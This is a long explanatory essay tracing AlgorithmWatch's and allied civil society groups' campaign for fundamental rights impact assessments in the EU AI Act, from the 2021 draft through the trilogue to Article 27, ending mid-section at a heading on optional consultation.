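# AlgorithmWatch's campaign for fundamental rights impact assessments in the EU AI Act

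## Why did AlgorithmWatch want the users of AI systems to assess their impact?

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Berlin. From 2021 to 2024, mostly together with other civil society groups, it pressed the European Union to make organisations examine what risky AI systems could do to people's rights before using them. The written result of such an examination is called a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Article 27 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a duty of this kind. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and Article 27 applies from 2 December 2027. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, says that some organisations deploying high-risk AI must now systematically study its effects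 on fundamental rights for the first time.

AlgorithmWatch's subject is wider than AI. Müller (2022), in *Sachverständigenstellungnahme*, a written statement for a hearing of the German parliament's digital committee, describes it as algorithmic decision-making that matters to society, whether the software predicts human decisions, predetermines them or makes them automatically. AlgorithmWatch prefers the term automated decision-making (ADM) systems, because the technique a system uses is a poor guide to the harm it does. Müller's example is SyRI, a Dutch system that used a spreadsheet and a script to produce risk profiles of people. AlgorithmWatch Switzerland, a sister organisation in Zurich, shares this work, much of which concerns public administration.

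### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed rules that sorted AI systems by risk. The rules would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and allow high-risk systems that met technical and documentation requirements. They would mainly require disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and would place no new duties on most other AI.

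A system could count as high-risk either because it was part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or because its use was listed in Annex III, which covered areas such as education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. *Statement with 118 organizations* (Aszódi, 2023) gives examples from the original list: systems that monitor students, assess creditworthiness, evaluate job-seekers or determine who gets welfare benefits. Outside product safety law, the list alone determined whether a use was high-risk, whatever the circumstances.

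The draft also divided responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If a job centre buys software that ranks unemployed people, the software company is the provider and the job centre is the deployer. (The 2021 draft called deployers "users", which Müller found misleading because that word means consumers in other EU laws.) Nearly all the duties fell on the provider, who had to manage risks, check the quality of the data, write technical documentation and check that the system met the law's requirements (a "conformity assessment").

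Most providers of Annex III systems could carry out that check themselves. Müller pointed out that only systems for remote biometric identification faced a check by an outside body, while software for predictive policing, migration control and recruitment did not. The Commission defended internal checks, combined with strong enforcement afterwards, as reasonable for a young sector in which "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, quotes that passage and replies that the Commission itself expected enforcement to be challenging. Müller objected that many providers are companies with a strong interest in getting their product to market.

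The draft AI Act placed only light obligations on the users of AI systems. Article 29 required them to follow the provider's instructions, use relevant input data where they controlled the input, monitor the system's operation, report serious problems and keep the logs. Nothing required them to assess whether the system suited their own purpose or how it would affect the people concerned. Like AlgorithmWatch, the digital rights organisation Access Now noticed this gap. Its *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) devotes a chapter to the "relative lack of obligations" on users.

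Müller argued that better training data alone cannot prevent unfair results, because they do not always stem from skewed data. A system enters a social setting with its own norms and inequalities, and its effects depend on how, where and for what purpose someone uses it. A provider can test whether a fraud-detection model is accurate on past cases, but it cannot know whether a particular welfare office will use the model's score to decide whom to telephone or whose payments to stop.

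### What data protection law leaves out

An obvious objection was that deployers already had to carry out an assessment. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The organisation must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. Article 29 of the Commission's proposed AI Act referred deployers to this duty.

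Müller thought it insufficient, mainly because data protection law applies only to personal data. Some AI systems make predictions about trends, events, objects or groups and may process no data about the people affected by the results. For example, a program that forecasts burglaries street by street need not contain any data about the residents whom the police then stop. Machine learning also bases predictions about one person on data about many others, and data protection law does not protect people from the consequences of other people's data.

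She also pointed to Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions but offers no protection where software only supports a human decision-maker. Software in high-risk areas is likely to be used this way, and it can still do great damage. Müller counted the Dutch childcare benefits algorithm among systems that may contribute to decisions only indirectly, and its use eventually led to the government's resignation.

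Müller's broadest argument, that data protection law is neither meant nor equipped to protect all fundamental rights, needs some qualification. Article 35 of the GDPR refers to risks to people's "rights and freedoms", so a careful data protection impact assessment can cover discrimination as well as privacy. But an assessment is required only when personal data is processed, and the GDPR does not require anyone to publish the results, whereas Müller wanted the public to have access to them.

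### The impact assessment tool for public authorities

By then AlgorithmWatch had its own model of a deployer's assessment, which grew out of a study of AI in public administration that it conducted with the University of Basel for the Canton of Zurich. *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* (June 2021) turned the ethical part of that work into a procedure that an authority could apply to any ADM system. Michele Loi wrote the paper in collaboration with Anna Mätzener, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp.

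They held public authorities to a higher standard because people cannot choose which authority they deal with. Someone who claims benefits has to go to the office responsible, whereas a customer who distrusts a bank's software can change banks. Authorities must also respect fundamental rights and act only within the law, and their decisions often have serious effects on individuals. Müller later added that authorities have access to sensitive personal data.

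The tool starts from four ethical principles: preventing harm, justice and fairness, autonomy, and beneficence, which means that a system should do some good. Three further principles (control, transparency and accountability) are means to those ends. Loi and colleagues took most of the list from the 2019 ethics guidelines of an expert group set up by the Commission, and they admitted that choosing among the many similar lists was somewhat arbitrary. They included beneficence because a framework that considered only harm would weigh against almost any innovation.

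An authority should first answer a checklist of nineteen questions while it is still planning the project. The questions cover whether the system influences decisions about people (a spell checker on a caseworker's computer does not) and whether it affects a legal right or the likelihood that someone will be sanctioned or attract the administration's attention. They also cover whether people can avoid the system, whether a wrong decision is reversible, hacking, outsourcing to private firms, and whether staff are competent to overrule the machine. If no answer signals a problem, the authority just keeps a record of its answers. Otherwise it must write a transparency report, and a flow chart shows which of the twenty items on a second checklist the report has to cover.

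Officials can record some of those items before the system is designed, such as the problem to solve and the names of those responsible. After testing, they can add how the system performs, how it compares with the previous practice, and which biases remain and why. They can fill in the last item, whether anyone has challenged the system's decisions, only once it is running. Officials therefore have to start the report during the project, because some of the information is impossible to reconstruct later.

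The tool deliberately produces no risk score. Loi and colleagues found scoring schemes from Canada, New Zealand and the World Economic Forum too vague to support a legal duty. When a "high" rating brings extra work, officials who would have to do it have a reason to choose "moderate", while other officials may exaggerate the risk to protect themselves. Loi and colleagues also distrusted schemes that count how many people a system affects. Such schemes could rate a program as low-risk if it ruined a few lives and slightly benefited everyone else, even though fundamental rights exist to protect the few as well.

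To show how the procedure works, they invented "Swiss COMPAS", a relative of an American program for predicting reoffending. In the example a Swiss canton gives judges a score for each prisoner who might be released on parole. Some of the canton's answers, and their consequences, look like this:

| Question in the first checklist | The canton's answer | What the transparency report must then cover |
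|---|---|---|
| Does the decision involve specially protected data? | Yes: gender, separated parents, friends with criminal records | Privacy aims and methods, people affected, remaining risks |
| Can the person prove the decision wrong without going to court? | No | Handling of complaints, monitoring, comparison with earlier practice |
| Does the system rely on a statistical model of people? | Yes | Definition and measurement of fairness, explanations, unresolved bias |
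| Does it rely on infrastructure outside the authority's control? | Yes: the formula is a company's trade secret | Effects on the administration's own staff |

In the most instructive section, on fairness, the canton reports that a score has the same meaning for both sexes. Men and women whom the program rates as safe reoffend at the same rate, and those it rates as dangerous would have reoffended at the same rate. But men who would not reoffend are more likely than such women to be kept in prison by mistake, and women who would reoffend are more likely than such men to go free. The canton cannot equalize both the meaning of a score and the risk of these mistakes, because men and women reoffend at different average rates. In the group that reoffends more often, more people score above the cut-off, including some who would not have reoffended. The assessment tool leaves the canton to decide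 which inequality is worse, but requires it to make that choice openly and give its reasons.

Other answers are less flattering. Nobody monitors the program after testing, and when asked who deals with challenges from prisoners, the canton replies "No one." Loi and colleagues meant the example as an honest report on an imperfect system, which critics could then press the canton to improve. It also exposes a weakness in the tool, since an authority could complete every item, publish embarrassing answers and continue with the project unchanged. A bad result should lead the authority to reconsider the project or spend more on it, but the tool gives outsiders no power to insist on this. It also doesn't specify who should fill in the first checklist. There is little evidence of how the tool works in practice. The OECD's *Impact Assessment Tool for ADM Systems in the Public Sector*, an entry in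 an international catalogue of AI tools, lists no use cases, though the catalogue relies on users to submit them.

On 16 December 2025 AlgorithmWatch announced a revised version of the tool on the tool's web page. Its *Publications* page lists the introduction to that version, *Using AI responsibly*, under an earlier date, 25 June 2025. The tool still has two stages but is now meant for companies as well as authorities. AlgorithmWatch recommends that they share the finished report within the organisation and "optimally" with the public. In 2021 it had wanted a mandatory public register for authorities, with exceptions where confidentiality required them.

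A joint project called HUMAN now combines the tool with a panel method from another organisation, Intersections. The panels include the people a system affects and the employees who work with it. A panel might have helped in the Swiss COMPAS example, where the canton worked out what prisoners wanted in a meeting with prosecutors, judges and lawyers.

### The submission of August 2021

Two months after publishing the tool, AlgorithmWatch responded to the Commission's consultation on the draft Act. AlgorithmWatch's *Draft AI Act*, which summarises the submission, asks for an impact assessment of every system that public or private actors deploy, so that its risk level can be determined case by case. The Commission's draft instead used a list to set a system's risk level, which determined the duties that applied. AlgorithmWatch wanted someone to examine each system in its setting before it was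 classified, whereas a FRIA for high-risk systems begins only after the law has classified the system. This earlier assessment would also catch harmful uses that the Commission had not thought of when it drafted Annex III.

The drawback of case-by-case assessment is that a company can't be sure which rules apply until it has done the work, and perhaps until a regulator has disagreed with it, whereas with a fixed list it knows in advance. The tool's short first stage suggests how AlgorithmWatch might have limited this burden, since a harmless system would need only a page or so of recorded answers. The two documents are somewhat inconsistent, though, because the submission refers to determining risk levels and the tool avoids grading risk. The criticism of fixed categories continued after the negotiations. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the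 finished Act, Ebers supports regulation by risk but argues that important provisions do not really follow it, and criticises the lack of case-by-case classification.

AlgorithmWatch wanted more from public authorities. In addition to the EU database of high-risk systems that the Commission had planned, it asked for a list of all the automated decision-making (ADM) systems that authorities use, whatever their risk level. The list would give each system's purpose, an explanation of its logic, who developed and deployed it, and the results of any impact assessment. Residents, journalists and researchers could then find out that a system existed, which people often need to know before they can contest a decision.

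The submission also asked that member states keep the freedom to set additional requirements for ADM systems. When the EU harmonises the rules for a market, member states may lose the right to impose stricter ones, and AlgorithmWatch feared that ADM systems would end up under less scrutiny than before. The outcome also mattered to its Swiss sister organisation because, as AlgorithmWatch pointed out in a notice for Swiss readers also headed *Draft AI Act*, the law would under certain conditions bind operators in Switzerland.

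This went well beyond a duty for high-risk systems, and AlgorithmWatch soon softened the demand. In her September 2022 statement, Müller asked for an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before and during every new deployment, "at least" for high-risk systems. She still wanted authorities to enter every AI system they used in the register, regardless of risk.

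## What did the campaign ask for, and what happened to it in the negotiations?

By November 2021 AlgorithmWatch had joined other organisations in a common position that asked for assessments of high-risk systems only. Ten groups drafted it, including AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations. They and a few others went on to write joint papers on the AI Act as a loose coalition with slightly changing membership. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists 115 signatories at the launch, and 123 organisations eventually signed.

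The signatories wanted every user of a high-risk system to conduct and publish a FRIA, which would also cover the environment and the broader public interest. They wanted users, not only providers, to register high-risk systems in the EU database. Like AlgorithmWatch in its August submission, they objected to fixing risk categories in advance, which they called "dysfunctional". But they no longer asked for case-by-case classification, only for a way to update the lists.

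### The coalition's draft article

In early 2022, nine of the groups, including AlgorithmWatch, drafted the demand as legal text for lawmakers to adopt. The full wording is in a working draft, EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*. It contains a short Article 29a, which would require users to name the people a system is likely to affect, and a long Article 29b on the assessment.

Suppose a job centre wanted to use software that ranks unemployed people. It would first name the groups the software was likely to affect, such as single parents or people with disabilities. It would then write down what the software was for, and where and for how long the centre would use it. It would check that this use was lawful, including under accessibility law and the AI Act itself, and assess the likely effects on fundamental rights, including indirect ones. It would give separate answers on harm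 to marginalised people, effects on the environment and any other damage to the public interest. Finally, it would set out how it planned to reduce the harms and how well it expected this to work.

During the assessment, the job centre had to notify national authorities and other interested parties, including equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, data protection agencies, trade unions and employers' associations, and give them six weeks to respond. If it found a particular risk to one group, such as single parents, it also had to approach organisations that represent that group. If it could find no adequate way to mitigate the harms, it could not use the system. If it went ahead, it had to publish the results in the EU database and repeat the whole procedure for each new deployment.

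AlgorithmWatch's own tool did not include the ban on using a system with unmitigated harms. But the job centre would have judged for itself whether its remedies were adequate, and nobody would have had to approve the assessment. The market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act, could have taken the findings into account if it later investigated. Otherwise, the coalition relied on affected people and public interest groups to read the published assessments and challenge the systems they objected to.

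A shorter published version, also headed *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, sets out the main argument, that a provider cannot foresee the context in which its system will be used. Müller made the same argument to the German parliament. The coalition's example is a facial authentication system that meets every technical requirement in the Act. Once a particular shopping centre installs it, the system may still put visitors under disproportionate surveillance, break data protection and discrimination law, and discourage people from exercising their rights. The provider's conformity assessment may reveal technical faults but cannot reveal these effects.

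The coalition also argued that if the law makes providers responsible for solving every problem, large technology companies end up setting the terms on which the state delivers public services, whether or not they have the expertise or interest to protect people's rights.

### Parliament's Article 29a

The European Parliament did not take up the idea at first, and the draft report its two lead committees released on 20 April 2022 did not mention impact assessments. In AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, the coalition welcomed several new duties for deployers, who would have to ensure human oversight and tell people when a high-risk system helped to make decisions about them. Public authorities would also have to register their high-risk systems. But the coalition warned that without impact assessments the Act would provide no meaningful accountability for deployers.

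Fourteen months later, Parliament included the duty in its negotiating position. It adopted the position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Amendment 413 inserted an Article 29a that combined the coalition's two articles. The legal opinion *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (Lawrence-Archer, 2023) reprints it in full.

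| | Coalition's draft, 2022 | Parliament's Article 29a, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Every user of an Annex III system | The same, except for critical infrastructure |
| Effects to examine besides fundamental rights | Inequality, environment, public interest | Environment |
| If the harms cannot be mitigated | No use | No use, and a duty to inform the provider and the regulator |
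| Six-week consultation | All users | All except small and medium-sized companies |
| Publication | Results, by all users | A summary, by public authorities and the largest online platforms |
| Repetition | Each new deployment | First use, and again if circumstances change |

Parliament kept the structure and most of the content, including the separate look at marginalised groups. It also added a useful requirement that deployers describe how they would oversee the system, handle complaints and provide redress.

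The campaign's biggest loss was on publication. Under Parliament's text, a private employer using recruitment software would have had to assess it, but rejected applicants could not have read the result. Parliament also let deployers reuse earlier assessments in similar cases, including the provider's, which fits poorly with the argument that only the deployer knows the context.

The coalition tried to win these points back when the trilogue began. In a trilogue, Parliament, the Council (representing the member states' governments) and the Commission negotiate a law's final text behind closed doors. A July 2023 statement, which AlgorithmWatch published as *Final EU negotiations*, called for all deployers, public and private, to conduct and publish an assessment before each deployment and to "meaningfully engage" civil society and affected people. AlgorithmWatch was one of the statement's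 thirteen drafters, and Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* lists all 150 organisations behind it.

They also objected to a change in Article 6, supported by both Parliament and the Council, that would let providers decide that a system in a listed area was not high-risk. In Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre* (2023), Daniel Leufer of Access Now warned that providers would be "hugely incentivised" to do so. If a provider did, the deployer would not have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights.

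### Would the assessment duplicate existing duties?

Opponents of Article 29a argued that it was redundant. Deployers already had to write data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), Article 9 of the draft Act made providers manage risks, and Articles 61 to 63 provided for monitoring and incident reports. The fullest reply to this argument is Lawrence-Archer's opinion of August 2023, written for the legal consultancy AWO. It is advocacy as well as legal analysis, since Avaaz, a campaign organisation that wanted to keep Article 29a, put it online.

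On DPIAs, Lawrence-Archer repeated Müller's point about personal data and added that "high risk" has different meanings in the two laws. Software that schedules job interviews is high-risk under the AI Act because it is used in recruitment, but choosing appointment times is unlikely to endanger anyone's rights in the sense of the GDPR, so no DPIA would be necessary. The example shows that the two duties differ, but it also helps the other side, because Parliament would have required a full rights assessment, usually with six weeks of consultation, for a simple scheduling tool.

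Other examples concern systems that process no personal data. One, about police patrols, closely resembles the burglary forecasts, and it is strong because the extra officers go to neighbourhoods with many ethnic minority residents. A navigation app that directs traffic through quiet streets and a railway that raises fares when demand is high are weaker examples, because Article 29a would probably not have covered them. Neither fits easily into Annex III, except perhaps under critical infrastructure, which Parliament had exempted.

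Lawrence-Archer accepted that a conscientious organisation could consider all fundamental rights in a DPIA, but doubted that many do. Official guidance in France, the Netherlands and Ireland emphasises privacy and data security. The Irish regulator's examples of risks include keeping data for too long, but not algorithmic discrimination. Lawrence-Archer conceded that this evidence is inconclusive, because organisations rarely publish their DPIAs. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, agrees that DPIAs usually give other rights minimal attention. He adds that a DPIA leads organisations to justify their decisions in data protection terms, which obscures how they weighed other rights.

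The two assessments also differ in that under the GDPR a regulator must intervene to stop a dangerous project, whereas Article 29a required the deployer not to start it.

The objection about providers is easier to answer. Lawrence-Archer imagined software that predicts how well someone solves problems. One customer might use it to set the starting level in an online game, and another to sort applicants for public administration jobs. No provider can manage the risks of every such use, and a duty to try would be unrealistic. Monitoring and incident reports help only after something has gone wrong.

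Where a DPIA and a FRIA overlap, Lawrence-Archer proposed carrying them out together, as Article 29a already required. That avoids duplication, but the joint exercise still takes more work than a DPIA alone. This extra work was a large part of the dispute. Wolters Kluwer's *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* reports that many critics, as well as the Council, complained about the burden.

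### The Council's "light version"

The Council's position, adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022, contained no impact assessment for deployers. Spain, which chaired the Council from July 2023, sought a compromise. It asked the other governments for their views on 29 June, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology. In a document of 10 July it asked whether they could be flexible, and Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request* reported that the Council might agree "subject to adjustments".

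Supporters of Article 29a spent the autumn trying to prevent those adjustments. In September more than sixty organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, signed an open letter, *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law* (2023). The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, the European Civic Forum and ECNL drafted the letter, and Amnesty International published it. The signatories backed Parliament's article and asked for public access to the assessments' findings. On 23 October AlgorithmWatch and eleven other groups wrote to Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, Parliament's two lead negotiators, urging them to resist any weakening of the assessments (*Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections*, 2023).

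A month later, the Spanish Presidency proposed diluting the FRIA to a "light version" in a note to the member states' ambassadors, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The Presidency considered some form of FRIA "absolutely necessary" to reach a deal with Parliament on the whole Act.

Only public bodies and private companies that provide services of general interest would have to carry out the assessment. The shopping centre in the coalition's example would be exempt, as would most private employers. Deployers would examine only what other legal duties, such as the DPIA, did not cover. They would check that the provider had met its obligations and focus on the remaining risks. The Presidency suggested that public bodies simply notify the market surveillance authority on a standard form instead of holding the six-week consultation.

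The duplication objection had therefore partly succeeded. Lawrence-Archer's joint exercise would have produced a complete account of a system's effects on people's rights. Under the Presidency's plan, the FRIA would cover only what the DPIA did not, so anyone who wanted the complete account would also need the DPIA, which was seldom public.

The assessment was also negotiated as part of a larger deal. The Presidency described it as closely linked to the list of banned practices and the exceptions for law enforcement, where governments had little room to compromise. In the same note, the Presidency proposed that police forces register their high-risk systems only in a non-public database.

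Industry's position is harder to establish because the most specific account comes from its opponents. In Avaaz's *A Call for Strong Protections of Fundamental Rights*, twelve organisations said that technology companies were lobbying hard against assessments by private firms and claiming that other EU laws already protected people. The outcome is consistent with their account but does not show how much the lobbying mattered, since the Council had its own objections.

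Avaaz also tried to show that businesses supported its position. In a poll of 800 people working in small and medium-sized Spanish businesses, 85.2% favoured a legal duty to assess effects on human rights (Avaaz, 2023). Only about a third of respondents were using or developing AI at work, so most had no experience of the systems they would have to assess.

The ambassadors approved a revised mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*, and the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. The final text left out most private deployers, as the Presidency had proposed, but it covers credit scoring and life and health insurance, which the Presidency's summary had not mentioned. Mantelero attributes the narrower scope to pressure from the Council and the Commission. The final text also dropped the consultation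 and the explicit mitigation plan.

### Who deserves the credit?

The coalition says it convinced the EU institutions to include the assessment. Its draft certainly influenced the wording of Parliament's text. Both versions require the "intended geographic and temporal scope of the system's use", list the same four kinds of bodies to consult in the same order, and give them six weeks. The duty to carry out an assessment was missing from the committees' draft report of April 2022 and appeared in Parliament's position the following year. These similarities do not prove that the coalition changed anyone's mind about the principle.

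The Dutch government also promoted the idea. It published a tool for assessing the effects of algorithms on human rights in July 2021, a month after AlgorithmWatch's tool and four months before the joint statement. In March 2022 the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, asked an audience in Brussels whether checks by developers and privacy assessments by deployers were enough, and pointed to the Dutch tool as a broader model. The coalition cited both the tool and her remarks. It wrote that the tool "requires" authorities to assess their systems. This was probably too strong, since the coalition also reported that Dutch members of parliament had voted to make such assessments mandatory. The Dutch example did not persuade the Council at first, and its unanimous position of December 2022 left the duty out.

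Gianclaudio Malgieri, Alessandro Mantelero and Vincenzo Tiani later launched the Brussels Privacy Hub's *Urgent appeal to approve a solid Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment* (2023), which asked for clear criteria, public summaries, the participation of affected people and a role for independent authorities. ANSA (2023) reported that more than 150 professors supported it. Avaaz said nearly 240,000 people had backed its own call. Both appeals came after Parliament's vote in June 2023, so they may have helped keep the assessment in the Act, but they cannot explain why Parliament adopted it.

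The Council's reason for changing course is better documented. The Presidency told governments to accept some form of assessment because Parliament would not otherwise agree to the Act. Anything campaigners achieved in the trilogue came mainly from encouraging Parliament's negotiators to keep insisting on an assessment.

AlgorithmWatch's own contribution is difficult to separate from the coalition's. Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, a copy of the 2022 reaction, links to the coalition's papers. EDRi hosted the paper on duties for users, while AlgorithmWatch hosted those on the EU database and on sustainability. This is a small clue that AlgorithmWatch took the lead on public registers, which it had already demanded on its own in 2021, and supported EDRi on impact assessments.

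There is little public evidence that AlgorithmWatch pressed the German government for the assessment, apart from Müller's statement to the Bundestag's digital committee in September 2022. That December, Germany and the other member states adopted the Council position, which left the assessment out.

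## How much of the demand survives in Article 27?

Article 27 keeps the campaign's central idea, but only for some deployers. The coalition's draft article also contained ten more specific demands. The final Act meets one, partly meets five and drops four.

### Who must assess, and what

Bodies governed by public law, such as ministries, cities and police forces, must assess nearly every Annex III system they use. So must private companies that provide public services. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples, so the duty can extend to a private hospital. Other companies must assess only systems used to evaluate people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The wording is in *Article 27*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

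Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure, meaning software that helps keep digital networks, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity safe. The rest of Annex III mostly concerns predictions or judgements about people. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, uses this to explain why the duty includes banks and insurers, because a wrong decision about a loan or an insurance policy can seriously affect someone's life. A wrong decision about a job can too, but lawmakers left out most private employers.

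The assessment has six parts:

- (a) the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
- (b) the period and frequency of use;
- (c) the categories of people and groups likely to feel the effects in the specific context;
- (d) the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- (e) the arrangements for human oversight, following the instructions for use;
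- (f) the measures to take if those risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint procedures.

Part (c) closely follows the coalition's short Article 29a. Part (b) keeps only half of another item, leaving out the coalition's demand that deployers state the geographic scope of the use. This information would have been useful for burglary forecasts, whose effect on residents depends on which streets the police cover.

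Part (d) depends on the provider's cooperation. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, read Article 13 as requiring providers to share the results of their own risk assessments with deployers. Mantelero finds the relevant provisions vague and would have preferred an explicit duty to disclose. If he is right, a city may have to describe the risks of a system it knows mainly from the manual.

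The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. If it considers any of the six parts out of date, it must update the information. Mantelero argues that this means it must revise the assessment itself, not just correct a form, but the deployer still decides whether anything relevant has changed. After completing the assessment, the deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard template. The AI Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, left all these rules unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* shows.

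### The ten demands

| The coalition's demand | What the AI Act provides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All deployers must assess | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit-scoring and life or health insurance systems | Partly met |
| A fresh assessment for each new deployment | First use, with reuse in similar cases and a duty to update | Partly met |
| A check that the use is lawful | No such item in Article 27 | Dropped |
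| A separate look at marginalised groups | Risks to all affected groups, with no mention of marginalised people | Partly met |
| Effects on the environment | No such item in Article 27 | Dropped |
| A plan to mitigate harms before use | Measures in case the risks materialise | Partly met |
| No use without adequate mitigation | No such rule in Article 27 | Dropped |
| Six weeks of consultation | A suggestion in Recital 96 | Dropped |
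| Publication of the results | A summary, from public authorities only, with exceptions for policing and migration | Partly met |
| Notification of an authority | Results go to the market surveillance authority | Met |

A few of these verdicts are debatable. Article 27 requires notification only after the assessment, which is too late for the comments the coalition wanted. The demand still counts as met because the regulator receives the results without having to ask. Mantelero points out that under the GDPR, regulators check impact assessments only on their own initiative or when a case goes to court.

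Lasek-Markey and Hogan note that the Act's preamble mentions environmental protection among the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a thorough deployer might consider environmental harm in its assessment. But the Charter's clause on the environment is about EU policies, and they doubt that individuals could rely on it directly in court.

### What the public can read

The rules on publication are elsewhere in the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, public authorities and those acting on their behalf must register their use of an Annex III system in the EU database before it begins. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what they must enter, including a summary of the FRIA's findings and, where applicable, a summary of the DPIA. The DPIA summary is a gain for outsiders, who could seldom read any part of a DPIA before.

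The duty to register is narrower than the duty to assess. A bank that scores borrowers must send the results of its assessment to the regulator, but it does not have to register, so borrowers may never see even a summary. A private hospital must register only if it is acting on behalf of a public authority.

### Three cases

The effect of these changes varies widely between deployers. The following cases assume that the provider has not used the Article 6 exemption to declare its system low-risk.

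Suppose a city plans to use software that scores benefit claims, with low scores leading to closer checks, and discovers that it wrongly gives low scores to single parents more often than to other claimants. Under the coalition's draft, the city would have had to consult equality bodies and an organisation that represents single parents, find an adequate remedy before using the software, and publish the results.

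Under Article 27, the city must identify single parents as an affected group, describe the risk to them, and explain how caseworkers will supervise the software and how claimants can complain. It must also notify the regulator and publish a summary. It does not have to consult anyone, and Article 27 does not expressly forbid it to use the software without solving the problem, although discrimination law still applies. If the city later uses the same software for housing benefit, it may be able to reuse the assessment. Still, a claimant can find out that the city uses the software and read a summary of the assessment's findings, which is a good part of what AlgorithmWatch wanted from a public register.

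The coalition's draft would have required a private employer that uses software to screen CVs, such as a supermarket chain, to carry out a full assessment and consult trade unions, among others. Rejected applicants could have read the results. The final Act requires none of this from the employer, so applicants depend on the software provider's own risk management.

The boundary also produces odd results. Lasek-Markey and Hogan point out that employers have to carry out an assessment if they are public bodies or provide public services. A private hospital would therefore have to assess the software it uses to recruit nurses, while a supermarket could use the same software without doing so. A bank would have to assess its credit scoring but not its recruitment.

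The coalition's draft held a police force that searches recorded footage for faces to the same consultation and publication requirements as any other deployer. Article 27 also requires the force to complete all six parts of the assessment, but the force registers its use in a secure section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. The entry contains only contact details and a link to the provider's entry, with no summary of the FRIA, so the market surveillance authority may be the only outside body that ever receives the findings.

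### The coalition's verdict

The coalition published its assessment of the final text on 3 April 2024. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) lists eleven contributors from nine organisations, including Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann and Nikolett Aszódi of AlgorithmWatch. Aszódi (2024) presented the assessment on AlgorithmWatch's website as a comparison of the law with "our collective demands". The contributors welcomed the inclusion of FRIAs but doubted that they would prevent violations, because deployers have no duty to judge or prevent harm and do not have to consult anyone, and because police and migration authorities can keep their assessments secret.

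#### Must deployers prevent the harm?

The coalition read Article 27 as a duty to list risks. The article does not expressly require a deployer to decide whether a risk is acceptable under fundamental rights law, or to prevent it where possible. Part (f) covers measures for when risks materialise, and the coalition warned that by then the harm has probably happened.

Mantelero reads the same words differently, distinguishing the materialisation of a risk from that of harm. He argues that a risk becomes real when a deployer designs a particular use of a system. If an authority plans a chatbot to advise people on family law, the risk of wrong advice exists from that point, and the authority must deal with it before anyone relies on the answers. He adds that the assessment must take place before deployment and concerns effects that the system "may produce". A law built on managing risk would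 make little sense if it required deployers to respond to harm that had occurred but not to harm they could foresee.

Mantelero's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but the coalition's fits the ordinary meaning of the words. People usually say a risk has materialised when the bad event happens, and complaint procedures mostly help after that. Parliament's version required a detailed mitigation plan, and the removal of that requirement also favours the coalition's reading, although Mantelero regards the plan as still implicit. A deployer that wants to do the minimum can make a respectable case that the text allows it.

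Mantelero sets demanding requirements for an assessment. A deployer should first ask whether it needs AI at all. It should then estimate, separately for each right, how likely an adverse effect is and how severe it would be. Likelihood combines the probability of the effect with the share of the potentially affected group exposed to it. Severity combines the gravity of the effect with the effort needed to reverse it. Likelihood and severity together give a rating from low to very high. Finally, the deployer should choose measures, show that they reduce the rating, and monitor the system in use.

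This is close to the scoring AlgorithmWatch rejected for its own tool in 2021, partly because it could overlook severe harm to a few people. Mantelero partly avoids that problem by measuring exposure within the affected group instead of the whole population, and by not letting a good result on one right offset a bad result on another. For example, strong protection of personal data does not make a discriminatory credit-scoring system acceptable. The other worry, that officials will choose the rating that saves them work, remains.

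It is also uncertain how much of this method is compulsory. Mantelero thinks an assessment without these elements would not be a proper FRIA. Gill-Pedro describes parts (a) to (f) as an exhaustive list of what the Act requires, which would make at least some of this method voluntary.

#### Does it matter that consultation is optional?

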